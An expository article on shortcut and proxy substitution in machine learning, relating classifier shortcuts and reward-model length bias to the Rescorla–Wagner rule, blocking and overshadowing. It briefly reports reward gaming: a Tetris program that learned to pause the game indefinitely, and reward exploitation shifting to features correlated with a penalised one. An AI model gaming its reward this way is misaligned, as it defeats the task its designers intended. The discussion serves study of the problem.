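# Which proxy a learner adopts after training removes the one it was using

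## Proxies, cues and the ways of removing them

In machine learning, a proxy is a feature that a learner can use to get low error or high reward in training, but that isn't what the designer wanted it to learn. For example, a classifier meant to recognise cows may learn to recognise pasture instead. If the designer changes the training so that pasture no longer helps, the classifier may learn to recognise cows, but often it adopts another proxy, such as fences. This is substitution, in which behaviour depends more on one proxy after the designer removes or penalises another. Psychologists who study conditioning found the same problem in animals much earlier, and their theories predict which feature a learner will use next.

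Rats in an Oxford laboratory once learned to find their way through a complex maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be using slight differences in the walls' colour, which was odd because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) tells the story on the word of Nicholas Rawlins, whose laboratory it was, so it is a well-sourced anecdote rather than a published experiment. Colour and odour were both cues, meaning features that carry information about the label or reward. Colour was the core feature, the one the experimenters meant the rats to use, and odour was the proxy.

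Image classifiers similarly rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut the objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and filled the holes with plausible scenery. Six representative classifiers still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The object mattered more than the scenery, since accuracy on objects against a plain background was only 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. When the researchers pasted objects into less and less related scenes, accuracy fell in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the most and the least similar pairings. In a supervised task like this one, where every training example comes with a correct label, a proxy is called a shortcut.

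### How networks and animals learn from error

A neural network computes its prediction from the input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains the network in small steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on some labelled examples, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. The training program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained network with new data, usually much less than the original training used.

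Some tasks have no correct label to compare the learner's output with. In reinforcement learning, the learner produces an output or an action, receives a number as reward, and changes its weights so that outputs that earn high reward become more likely. For language models, that number often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score answers. Proxies also occur here, and can be features of the learner's own output, such as the length of an answer. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game, which put off losing indefinitely.

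In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter presents a cue, such as a tone, follows it with an outcome, such as food or a mild shock, and measures a response. With food, the response may be salivation; with shock, it may be how much a rat slows its lever pressing when the tone comes on. The response indirectly measures the cue's associative strength, V, the weight the cue carries in the animal's prediction of the outcome. In extinction, the experimenter then presents the tone repeatedly without the outcome, and responding falls.

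Pairing a cue with an outcome does not guarantee learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes Leon Kamin's intuition that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule in which the change in a cue's strength depends on the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome predicted from all the cues present. The more one cue predicts the outcome, the less the animal learns about the others present, and both blocking and overshadowing follow from this.

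Siegel and Allan also point out that the rule is mathematically equivalent to the "delta rule" for training a network with only an input layer and an output layer. This equivalence is the main reason to expect conditioning theory to be of any use in machine learning, but it is a limited reason because modern networks have many layers in between.

### Predictivity, salience and redundancy

Predictivity is how reliably a cue agrees with the label or reward in the training data. For a cue with two values, it is the probability of agreement, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. With more classes, the useless level is lower. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlay textures on images from ten classes and set the probability *p* that the texture matches the class. The texture carries no information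 about the class at *p* = 0.1 and all of it, about 3.3 bits, at *p* = 1.

Salience is how fast a cue gains weight for a given prediction error. A bright light may become an effective signal in fewer trials than a faint tone, even if both predict food equally well. The closest concept in research on neural networks is availability, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* as how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. They found that a model can rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one. Availability and predictiveness are hard to separate fully in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), strengthening a shortcut's correlation with the true label also raised its measured availability.

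Two cues are redundant when they carry the same information about the label in the training data, so a learner could use either one alone. Hermann and colleagues instead use the word for copies of a single feature within the input. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the task using shape, number of white pixels or location. People classify such pictures by shape. A plain three-layer network learned location, and did no better than chance once the stars and moons moved.

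More data of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a learner predicts by adding up its cues, each multiplied by a weight, and cues A and B take the same value on every training example. Only the sum of their two weights then affects any prediction on those examples, so weights of 4 and 2 give exactly the same loss as 0 and 6, or 6 and 0. Something outside the data must determine which pair the learner ends up with, whether the starting weights, the salience of each cue, or the order in which the learner met them. The same problem arises well beyond this simple model. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, notes that two causal accounts of a task can produce identical training data and still disagree about the right answer in every case where a shortcut does not match the label.

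### Four ways of removing a cue

The designer can withhold the cue, randomise it against the label, penalise its use, or erase it from the network's internal representation. Researchers call all of these "removing" a shortcut, but the methods leave the learner in quite different states.

Withholding a cue means removing it from the input. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names from the résumés would not have helped, because the model inferred gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges. So withholding a cue leaves redundant cues in the input. It also tends to leave the withheld cue's weight unchanged. In a learner that adds up its cues, the correction to each weight is proportional to that cue's input. An absent cue has an input of zero, so its weight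 gets no correction.

Deep networks are not so simple, but Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found much the same thing in them. They trained a standard image classifier on small photographs in ten classes and added to 60% of the images a tiny box whose position gave away the class. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. At a medium learning rate (the size of each training step) the result looked respectable, with 75.7% accuracy on box-free images. The old cue was still in charge whenever it came back:

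| Test images | Accuracy after fine-tuning without boxes |
|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% |
| Box in the position that matches the class | 98.4% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% |
| Box kept, picture underneath swapped for another | 83.4% (counting the box's class as correct) |

Large learning rates could break the dependence, though Lubana and colleagues warn that they are likely to distort useful features too.

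Randomising keeps the cue in the input but breaks its relation to the label. For example, the designer pastes cows and camels onto grass and sand at random. The cue is now often wrong, so relying on it produces errors and training reduces its weight. In Alavi's linear model, the weight of a fully randomised cue goes to exactly zero. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the cue kept some of its weight. Of the four methods, randomising is the closest to extinction, in which a conditioned animal hears a tone without the outcome it used to predict, whereas withholding the cue is more like not playing the tone at all.

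Degrading a cue is different from randomising it, though the two are easily confused. Park and colleagues found that classifiers' use of texture depended far more on its correlation with the class than on its visibility. They fitted simple classifiers on top of several fixed image networks and tested them on images whose object and texture belonged to different classes. Classifiers fitted on blurred or otherwise degraded images, in which the texture still matched the class perfectly, named the texture's class 77.3% of the time and the object's class 5.6%. Those fitted on clear images, in which the texture matched the class only by chance, named the texture's class 4.9% of the time and the object's class 56.9%.

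Randomising a cue does not prevent a learner from adopting it later, either. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks from the start on images whose texture predicted the class only at chance level, and these networks chose the texture's class on only 6.8% of conflicting images. After one further pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive, they chose it on 82.7%. These networks had never learned the texture before, so the result is evidence of how fast a network can learn a salient cue, not of a hidden memory of it.

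Penalising a cue lowers the reward whenever the cue appears. Suppose a reward model scores long answers too highly. The designer can replace its score *r* with *r* − λ*L*, where *L* is the length of the answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. The language model can still write at length, and the reward model still scores length too highly, but the penalty offsets the excess. The offset is exact if λ is well chosen, but if λ is too large, brevity becomes a proxy of its own. The penalty does not correct the excess reward for other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the optimisation pressure to exploit the reward remains after the penalty and moves to features correlated with the penalised one.

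Erasing removes a cue from the network's internal activity. If the activity that encodes "grass" lies along a single direction, the designer can subtract the component in that direction before it reaches the later layers. The photographs and their labels don't change, so grass remains a useful cue for any further training. Erasure may also be applied at too late a layer to remove the cue's influence. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took an image containing a cue and a matched copy without it, then replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy, one layer at a time. In early layers this reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction. By the deeper layers, the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the representation, and the same replacement had little effect.

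### Weight gain and unmasking

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 commencement address, Richard Feynman told a story that reads like a case of serial substitution. A man named Young wanted rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them, but they kept going to the door where the food had been before. He made the doors look alike, then changed the smells, then covered the corridor to hide the laboratory lights, and the rats could still tell which door it was. They were going by the sound of the floor, and didn't have to learn the intended rule until he laid the corridor in sand. The essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces this to experiments by John Shepard and his student Quin Curtis at the University of Michigan, and concludes that Feynman probably had the name and the year slightly wrong. Curtis spread sand an inch and a half deep, and the rats performed substantially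 worse.

Feynman's version does not show whether the rats learned about the floor because the other cues had gone or had known about it all along. He adds that relaxing any one of the conditions was enough for the rats to find the old door, which suggests that they could use several cues but does not show when they learned each one. The experiments on networks have the same ambiguity.

For example, suppose a classifier decides between "cow" and "camel" using three cues: the background, with weight 4; a fence, with weight 2; and the animal's shape, which is the core feature, with weight 1. It adds a cue's weight if the cue favors "cow" and subtracts it if the cue favors "camel". A positive total means "cow". For a photograph of a cow on grass, with the kind of fence that usually appears with camels, the total is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so the classifier correctly answers "cow".

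Removing only the background's vote leaves a total of −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier answers "camel". The fence now determines the answer, though its weight is still 2. In unmasking, a remaining cue takes control without getting stronger, because the cue that outweighed it is gone.

Suppose instead that background and fence had agreed on every training example, so that both contributed to the prediction, and that the designer randomises the background and retrains. Errors that the background used to prevent reappear, and the fence gains weight by correcting them, a mechanism called weight gain. If the fence takes over all of the background's share, its weight rises from 2 to 6 and the total becomes −6 + 1 = −5. The answer is "camel" again, and a record of right and wrong answers would be the same as before.

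Unmasking and weight gain do differ in the score behind the answer. Reversing only the fence, from the camel kind to the cow kind, changes the total by twice the fence's weight, which is 4 points after unmasking and 12 after weight gain. They also differ in timing. Unmasking appears as soon as the background stops contributing to the score, before any retraining, while weight gain needs further training. So if a designer erases a cue and leaves every later weight fixed, the cue that takes over can only have been unmasked. The test is less clear in deep networks, because the effect of one cue can depend on which others are present, and a single removal may well produce some unmasking and some weight gain.

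Alavi's model is a pure case of unmasking. Its cues are independent given the label, and for cues of equal size, each cue's weight is the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. (Alavi calls this quantity "salience", though it measures predictivity.) Cues with weights of 4, 2 and 1 would agree with the label about 98%, 88% and 73% of the time. Randomising one cue leaves the other weights unchanged, but the model starts to misclassify some groups of images because a shortcut that happened to favour the correct label no longer helps to outweigh one that favours the wrong label. Alavi calls this a "loss of accidental support" and proposes it as a mechanism for the Whac-A-Mole effect, in which mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on another. Real cues are seldom so independent, and when they overlap, the remaining cues can also gain weight.

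The two processes lead to different predictions about which cue will control behaviour next. Under unmasking, it is the remaining cue that already had the most weight, which a designer could in principle identify before removing anything. Under weight gain, it depends on how quickly each remaining cue gains weight from the errors that return after the removal, so even a cue that had almost no weight beforehand might take control. The prediction therefore depends on the remaining cues, the training history and the method of removal.

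## The Rescorla–Wagner rule and what it forecasts after a cue is removed

The Rescorla–Wagner rule puts numbers on how strong each remaining cue already is and how fast it can get stronger. Its uses extend well beyond animals, and Siegel and Allan describe some in social psychology, human category learning and even colour aftereffects. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

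### Reading the rule

Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue *i*, and ΔVᵢ is its change over one trial. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) defines λ as the level at which learning stops, which depends on the size of the outcome. A strong shock has a higher λ than a weak one, and λ is zero on a trial with no shock. ΣV, the summed strength of all the cues present, is the learner's prediction, and λ − ΣV is the prediction error. The cues gain strength when the outcome exceeds the prediction and lose strength when it falls short.

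The other two symbols, αᵢ and β, lie between 0 and 1 and together set the fraction of the error added to a cue's associative strength on each trial. αᵢ is the cue's salience, and β depends on the outcome.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule introduced a single error shared by all the cues present, calculated from their summed strength. Once the cues jointly predict the outcome, none of them gains any more strength. In earlier theories, such as Bush and Mosteller's, a cue kept gaining strength until its own strength reached λ, whatever other cues were present. Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020), in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*, identify the shared error as the critical change.

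The rule also leaves the associative strength of absent cues unchanged and treats each cue's salience as fixed. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for simulating conditioning experiments that makes both assumptions explicit. The program gives each cue a presence value of 1 or 0 on every trial and updates only the cues that are present. It bases a cue's salience on its physical intensity, so salience doesn't change with experience. Rival accounts let absent cues change or let salience vary with experience. Users can, however, enter one value of β for trials with the outcome and another for trials without it.

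### Deriving overshadowing and blocking

Suppose a learner sees three cues, A, B and C, with saliences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and that β and λ are both 1. In the cow classifier, A could be the grassy background, B the fence and C the animal's shape, which is the core feature and the hardest of the three to learn. All three cues are present on every trial and the outcome always follows, so they are equally predictive.

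On the first trial the learner predicts 0, so the error is 1. A gains 0.30, B gains 0.15 and C gains 0.05, which brings the prediction to 0.50. On the second trial the error is 0.50, so each cue gains half as much as before. The error keeps halving, and the strengths approach 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In general, when cues start from zero and always appear together, their strengths approach shares of λ proportional to their saliences.

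This effect is called overshadowing. Trained alone, C would eventually reach a strength of 1, but it would need 14 trials to get halfway. Trained with A and B, it stops at 0.10 because the other two remove most of the error before C has gained much. More trials of the same kind don't help, since no error is left to learn from. A also ends below the strength of 1 it would reach alone, so the overshadowing is mutual but unequal.

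In blocking, a learner sees A alone with an outcome until A's strength is 1, then sees A and B together with the same outcome. The prediction is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is zero and B gains no strength on any of the joint trials. The rule had to explain a result of Kamin's that Pearce and Bouton describe. Kamin gave rats a foot shock after one stimulus, then the same shock after that stimulus together with a second one, and the rats learned very little about the second.

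Real pretraining leaves A's strength below 1, so blocking is usually incomplete. Each trial with A alone removes 30% of the remaining error, so after five trials 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, is left. B has half of A's salience, so when it is added, it takes a third of that remainder and ends at a strength of about 0.06. Without the pretraining, it would have ended at 0.33. Five trials of A therefore block 83% of what the learner would otherwise have learned about B.

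### Removing A

Return to the learner with strengths of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It depends mostly on A, and the designer now wants to stop this. The rule gives different results for different ways of doing so:

| What happens to A | Training trials | Final A | Final B | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | ABC earns 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Withheld | BC earns 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Randomised | ABC and BC both earn 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
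| Penalised | ABC earns 0.5, BC earns 1 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Extinguished alone | A alone earns 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the designer withholds A, the prediction drops from 1 to 0.40, leaving an error of 0.60. B is three times as salient as C, so B gains 0.45 and C gains 0.15 as the learner corrects the error. The designer hoped the learner would turn to C, the core feature, but B gains most of the strength. Learning then stops because the prediction is back at 1 and no error remains. A keeps its 0.60 throughout because the rule updates only cues that are present.

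Erasing A from the network's internal activity has the same effect if the erasure is complete. At first B and C stay at 0.30 and 0.10, so B contributes three times as much to the prediction as C. Any retraining then raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. Unmasking and weight gain both favour B here, so we cannot tell from the new cue which process was at work.

To see the effect of randomising A, suppose trials with and without it alternate. The first trial without A has an error of 0.60, so B rises to 0.39 and C to 0.13. On the next trial A is back and the prediction is 1.12, which is too high. All three cues lose some strength, A the most because it is the most salient. This continues until the predictions are right both with and without A, which is possible only if A contributes nothing. Because B and C are present on every trial, their strengths always change in a ratio of three to one, so they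 end at the same values as if A had been withheld.

Penalising A lowers its strength further. The learner now earns 0.5 less whenever A is present, so A's strength falls to −0.50, which accounts for the difference. A bigger penalty would lower it more. Pearce and Bouton describe the equivalent in animals, conditioned inhibition, in which an experimenter pairs one stimulus with an outcome but omits the outcome when a second stimulus accompanies the first. The second stimulus acquires negative strength and suppresses responses to other cues. If the experimenter later pairs it with the outcome, the animal is slow to learn the association. In the same way, too large a penalty on length gives length negative strength, which makes brevity a proxy.

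The penalty strengthens B and C only because some trials lack A. If A were present on every trial and each trial earned 0.5, the learner would expect too much every time. The three cues would share the loss in proportion to their salience and end at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The penalty would therefore halve the strength of every cue, including the core feature, and leave A the strongest.

Extinction alone produces no substitution in strength. When A is presented by itself without the outcome, it loses 30% of its remaining strength on each trial and approaches zero, while B and C are absent and do not change. B now has the most influence, but only because A has lost its own. The missing 0.60 can still be learned, and B and C will divide it as before once the designer resumes rewarded trials with them.

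### When the old training data come back

The methods also differ in what happens if training later returns to the original trials, with A, B and C all present and always rewarded. After withholding, the three strengths add up to 1.60, so the learner predicts 0.60 more reward than it receives. The cues lose this excess in proportion to their salience, leaving A at 0.24, B at 0.57 and C at 0.19. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, works through a similar case with two cues, called the overexpectation effect. An experimenter trains each cue separately until its strength is about 1, then presents them together with the usual single reward. The prediction is about 2 and the error about −1, so both cues lose strength even though the animal is still getting rewards.

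After extinction the sum is only 0.40, so all three cues gain, ending at 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. In both cases, returning to the original training data leaves B ahead of A, although the same data had first put A well ahead.

After A is randomised, the associative strengths of B and C already add up to 1, so there is no error and A's strength stays at zero. B and C now block the cue that used to overshadow them. This would help the designer, but only if the learner makes almost no errors without A. Park and colleagues trained networks with uninformative textures, and these networks began using texture within a single pass once it became predictive. That is evidence against blocking only if the networks were already classifying the objects almost perfectly.

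### How training history changes the forecast

So far B has always been ahead of C. Now suppose that the learner first trains on A and C alone, perhaps because the early photographs contained no fences. A and C divide the prediction six to one and reach 0.86 and 0.14. The designer then adds B to every trial. The error is already zero, so B stays at zero however long this phase lasts. Then the designer withholds A:

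| Trials since the designer withheld A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.64 | 0.36 |

C leads at first because it is the only remaining cue with any strength, but B overtakes it on the second trial and stays ahead. Unmasking now favours C, while weight gain favours B. A test straight after the removal would therefore suggest that the learner had turned to the core feature, but a slightly later test would show that it had adopted another proxy. Networks usually take far smaller steps, so B could take thousands of updates to overtake C, but it would do so at the same stage of relearning.

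When the remaining cues always appear together, each one's final strength is its strength before the removal plus a share of the missing prediction. That share is the cue's salience divided by the total salience of the remaining cues. B therefore ends at 0 + 0.75 × 0.86 = 0.64, and C ends at 0.14 + 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.36. C ends higher than the 0.25 it reached in the first example because B was not part of the earlier training.

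If B's strength is zero when the designer removes A, and C already has more than a third of the total strength, the formula predicts that B will never catch up. This suggests that a designer may be able to protect the core feature by building it up before the learner meets a salient proxy, even if the proxy is later present on every example.

### Salience and predictivity

In these examples B and C are redundant, so salience and history determine which one the learner favors. This no longer holds if the cues sometimes disagree, because some combinations of strengths then predict better than others.

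Suppose two new cues, X and Y, agree with the outcome on 70% and 90% of trials. The outcome occurs on half the trials, and the cues make their mistakes independently. X is more salient, at 0.30 against 0.05 for Y. Averaged over the random order of trials, X's strength rises quickly and peaks at about 0.55 on the 18th trial, when Y's is only 0.23. X then loses strength because of its mistakes. Y overtakes it after about 54 trials, and the average strengths settle near 0.19 for X and 0.78 for Y. Different saliences would change how long the strengths take to settle, but not their final averages.

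So the learner eventually relies more on the more predictive cue, but if training stopped after 20 trials, it would still rely mostly on the less predictive one. The final strengths are those that minimize the average squared error. If β differs between trials with and without the outcome, as Fixman and colleagues' program allows, errors on one kind of trial count for more and the final strengths shift somewhat.

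The same reasoning gives a way to move a learner from B to C. After A is withheld, B has a strength of 0.75 and C has 0.25, and C would never catch up if training continued unchanged. Suppose one trial in ten is replaced with a counterexample, half of them showing C alone with the outcome and half showing B alone without it. C is then the only perfect predictor and will eventually take all the strength. On average, C's strength matches B's after about 107 trials, of which about 11 are counterexamples.

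*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models reinforcement learning with what it calls a latent policy gradient method. The method's account of how an agent learns values closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and also predicts blocking and overshadowing. Feature salience and previously learnt values both affect how the agents generalise, but the paper suggests that much longer training might reduce their effect. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, longer training would do this only if the training data contained cases where the cues disagreed.

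### The same rule as gradient descent

In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule to train ADALINE, a machine that classified patterns. The delta rule is the machine-learning equivalent of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists published twelve years later. In *Keeping it simple*, Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020) describe the psychologists' version as an accidental rediscovery. The delta rule, also called the Widrow–Hoff rule, is gradient descent on squared error in a linear model, which sums its weighted features.

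The derivation takes only a few lines. Let feature *i* have size *sᵢ* when it is present and zero when it is absent, and let *wᵢ* be its weight. The feature then contributes *Vᵢ* = *wᵢsᵢ* to the prediction. The loss is half the squared error, ½(λ − ΣV)². The slope of this loss with respect to *wᵢ* is −*sᵢ*(λ − ΣV), so a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weight by

Δwᵢ = ηsᵢ(λ − ΣV)

Multiplying both sides by *sᵢ* turns the change in weight into a change in contribution:

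ΔVᵢ = ηsᵢ²(λ − ΣV)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with αᵢβ equal to η*sᵢ*². Salience in a linear model is therefore proportional to the square of the feature's size, and a feature that is twice as large gains strength four times as fast. In the running example, A is six times as salient as C, so it would be only about 2.4 times as large.

Gradient descent also explains why the final strengths depend on training history. Milin and colleagues connect the rule with the principle of minimal disturbance, which says that a learner should correct its current error while changing what it has already learned as little as possible. After the designer withholds A, infinitely many pairs of strengths for B and C would predict perfectly. Gradient descent reaches the pair whose weights are closest to the starting weights. This pair minimises the sum of the squared changes in strength, each divided by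 the cue's salience. A different starting point leads to a different pair, as the example with the late fence showed.

Widrow concluded that the quality of learning depends only on the number of examples. Milin and colleagues contrast this with animal research showing that the order of the examples also matters, because relations an animal learns first can block the learning of later ones.

The match is exact for a linear model that learns from squared error, including a final linear layer trained with that loss on top of a frozen network. Most classifiers instead use cross-entropy, for which the error is the correct label minus the predicted probability. The features still share one error, so they still compete. But the predicted probability never quite reaches 1, so a blocked cue would gain strength very slowly instead of not at all. Deep networks depart further from the rule because training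 also changes the features, so a cue's salience can change.

### Attention layers that follow the rule

Some networks contain the rule in their architecture. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention layers to bring information from earlier in the input to the item they are processing. A linear attention layer keeps a matrix as a memory. For each item, it computes a key and a value and stores their association in the matrix. A later item can then retrieve the value with a query that resembles the key.

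*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compares theories of animal learning with the rules that different linear attention layers use to update this matrix. One such layer, DeltaNet, retrieves what the matrix already holds for the new key, subtracts it from the new value and stores only the difference. If we treat the key as the cue, the value as the outcome and the matrix as the associative strengths, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. Plain linear attention stores the whole value, which Qiao identifies with older theories in which a cue gains strength just by occurring with an outcome.

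Only the layers that correct errors should therefore show blocking. Qiao measures it with an index that compares the response to B after pretraining on A with the response after pretraining on an irrelevant cue. An index of 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. For the DeltaNet update, Qiao proves that the index is

1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

where α is the learning rate and *p* is the number of pretraining trials. The number of later trials with A and B together makes no difference. With α = 0.3, five pretraining trials give 0.83, as in the calculation above, and eight give 0.942. Qiao's simulations matched the formula to within 10⁻⁷ at five learning rates. For plain linear attention the index is exactly zero.

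The formula holds only if the network represents A and B together as the sum of their separate representations. When Qiao rescaled the combined representation to a standard length, the index for the same eight trials fell to 0.672. A real network might well do some similar rescaling, so even one that follows the rule exactly may not show the full effect.

These results follow from the algebra, so the more informative test used small models, with one or two layers, trained to recall random pairs but never shown a blocking experiment. In the one-layer models, the index was 0.084 with the DeltaNet rule and 0.002 with plain linear attention. The index compares only the direction of the output, which is a poor guide to associative strength, so Qiao ran a second test. It paired B with another cue that predicted a different outcome and measured how far B could still shift the response towards its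 own outcome. This gave 0.103 for DeltaNet and 0.017 for plain linear attention. Blocking persisted after training where the theory predicts it, but on both measures it was only about a tenth of what the formula gives.

Softmax attention, the standard kind, has no counterpart among the learning theories. It compares the query with the earlier keys and returns an average of their values, weighted by similarity, with weights that add up to 1. Qiao found no blocking in the calculation (an index of 0.000) and almost none in the trained models (0.014 on the second test). Softmax attention also showed no overshadowing, responding equally to two cues when one was three times as salient as the other. The DeltaNet update responded 3.12 times as strongly to the more salient cue.

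The overshadowing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because plain linear attention, in which cues don't compete at all, gave a ratio of 3.04, almost the same as DeltaNet's. Overshadowing means that the weaker cue would have done better alone, but the ratio shows only that a layer responds more to salient cues.

The rules differed more clearly in extinction, when a cue was presented without its outcome. This removed 97% of the response under the DeltaNet update and none under plain linear attention. The DeltaNet update also left almost no trace of the old association. After extinction, one new pairing produced a response only 1.06 times as large as a single pairing produces for a completely new cue. In animals, an extinguished response comes back by itself after a delay, but that did not happen here. Across 60 trained models in 20 settings, the largest average rise was 0.29% of the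 original response.

Qiao warns that the match concerns associations the network forms in context, while it processes one input with fixed weights. The match doesn't cover the slow training of those weights by gradient descent. The experiments therefore apply to a cue that stops being useful partway through a prompt, and are not evidence that fine-tuning a language model produces blocking. Likewise, the lack of blocking in softmax attention doesn't show that a transformer using it would avoid blocking during training.

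### Forecasts

The following forecasts assume that the learner adds up its cues, that salience stays fixed and that absent cues don't change.

1. Immediately after a removal, before any retraining, the learner relies most on whichever remaining cue was already strongest.

2. During retraining, redundant cues divide the missing prediction in proportion to their salience. A salient cue that had little or no strength before the removal can therefore overtake the early leader.

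3. The remaining cues gain more when the removed cue carried more of the prediction. Removing a cue with little strength causes little substitution.

4. Withholding a cue and randomising it strengthen the remaining cues equally. But a withheld cue still has its old influence when it reappears, while a fully randomised cue has none and takes as long to relearn as a new cue of the same salience.

5. A penalty larger than the one needed to make a cue neutral gives it negative strength, so the learner comes to favour outputs without it. Other cues gain strength only if the training includes examples that lack the penalised cue.

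6. Extinguishing a cue by itself adds no strength to the others. They gain only when the learner meets rewarded examples again.

7. A cue that first appears when the learner already predicts well stays weak for as long as the older cues keep working. If the designer then removes an older cue, the new one gains strength at the full rate that its salience allows.

8. If a proxy and the core feature agree on every training example, longer training does not move the learner from one to the other. If they sometimes disagree, the learner shifts towards the more predictive one, and does so slowly when that cue is the less salient.

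## Animal experiments on blocking, overshadowing and extinction of the winning cue

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinguishing one cue by itself does not strengthen the others. Psychologists have tested this in animals since about 1980, with conflicting results. Experimenters usually train an animal with two cues, A and B, so that A (the winning cue) controls its behaviour and B (the losing cue) has little effect. They then present A many times without the outcome and test B. If the animal never learned much about B, its response to B should stay weak. If it did learn about B, but its memory of A kept that learning from showing, the response should now appear.

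### Kamin's experiment

Kamin's rats pressed a bar for occasional food, which kept them pressing steadily. Seraganian (2022) describes the two groups in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. The control group had eight trials on which an 80-decibel white noise and an overhead light came on together, followed by a brief foot shock. The experimental group first had 16 trials on which the noise alone came before the shock, then the same eight trials as the control group. Kamin then turned on the light by itself and measured how much the rats slowed their pressing.

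The measure is the suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the number during the cue plus the number in an equal period just before it. A rat that stops pressing scores 0, and a rat that ignores the cue scores 0.5. A rat that presses 20 times before the light and 5 times during it scores 5/25, or 0.2. Both groups had seen the light come before a shock eight times, but only the control group feared it, averaging about 0.05 on the first test trial while the experimental group averaged 0.45.

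Kamin chose two cues, a noise and a light, that rats learned to fear equally fast. Each took about eight pairings when trained alone, and learning about one had little effect on how fast the rats learned about the other. The light could also block the noise. Neither cue was stronger to begin with, so the order of training explains the result.

To study overshadowing, he made the cues unequal by lowering the noise to 50 decibels. Rats could still learn to fear this faint noise when it was presented alone. But rats trained with the noise and light together from the start scored 0.45 when they later heard the noise by itself, so they hardly feared it. A standard overshadowing experiment trains one group on both cues and another on the weaker cue alone, then tests both groups on the weaker cue.

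Overshadowing does not always occur. In rats that stop licking a water tube when they expect a shock, it weakens with extended training, longer cues, closely spaced trials or an unreliable link between cue and shock, according to a list in Schmidt and De Houwer (2019). The effect of extended training is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because once A and B together predict the shock, no error remains, and further trials of the same kind should leave B as weak as before.

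### The dispute over blocking

Blocking has a large literature, covering species from humans to honey bees and snails, but Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, failed to obtain it reliably in 15 experiments with mice and rats. They had obtained blocking before and only wanted a dependable procedure for studying its brain mechanisms. They based 14 of the experiments on published procedures and made the last an exact replication with a large sample. The series includes every animal blocking experiment that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004, except two early failures with missing details, so selective reporting by this laboratory can't explain the result. Selective reporting elsewhere might have made blocking look more dependable than it is.

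Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures should have been expected. In ten experiments, A and B were cues to the same sense, such as two sounds. The Rescorla–Wagner rule assumes that everything an animal has learned about A carries over when A and B appear together. In later theories, the animal can treat the pair as partly new, especially when A and B are alike. Only some of A's strength then carries over, so the outcome still surprises the animal and it learns about B. Soto had published simulations of three such models before the dispute, and all three predicted weaker blocking for similar cues.

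In three more of the experiments, including the exact replication, even the control group barely responded to B, so there was little response to block. That leaves two failures, both in mice, and Soto considers two failures unremarkable.

Maes and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without the three experiments in which the controls barely responded, and still found substantial evidence against blocking. Maes, Krypotos and Boddez also denied that theory predicts their results in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising*, a reply to Soto. Soto's explanation has a gap, since he knew of no direct test of whether similar cues weaken blocking and acknowledged that some earlier experiments found blocking within a single sense. Seraganian, who takes Soto's side, mentions pigeons in which a line pattern and a sound both blocked learning about colour.

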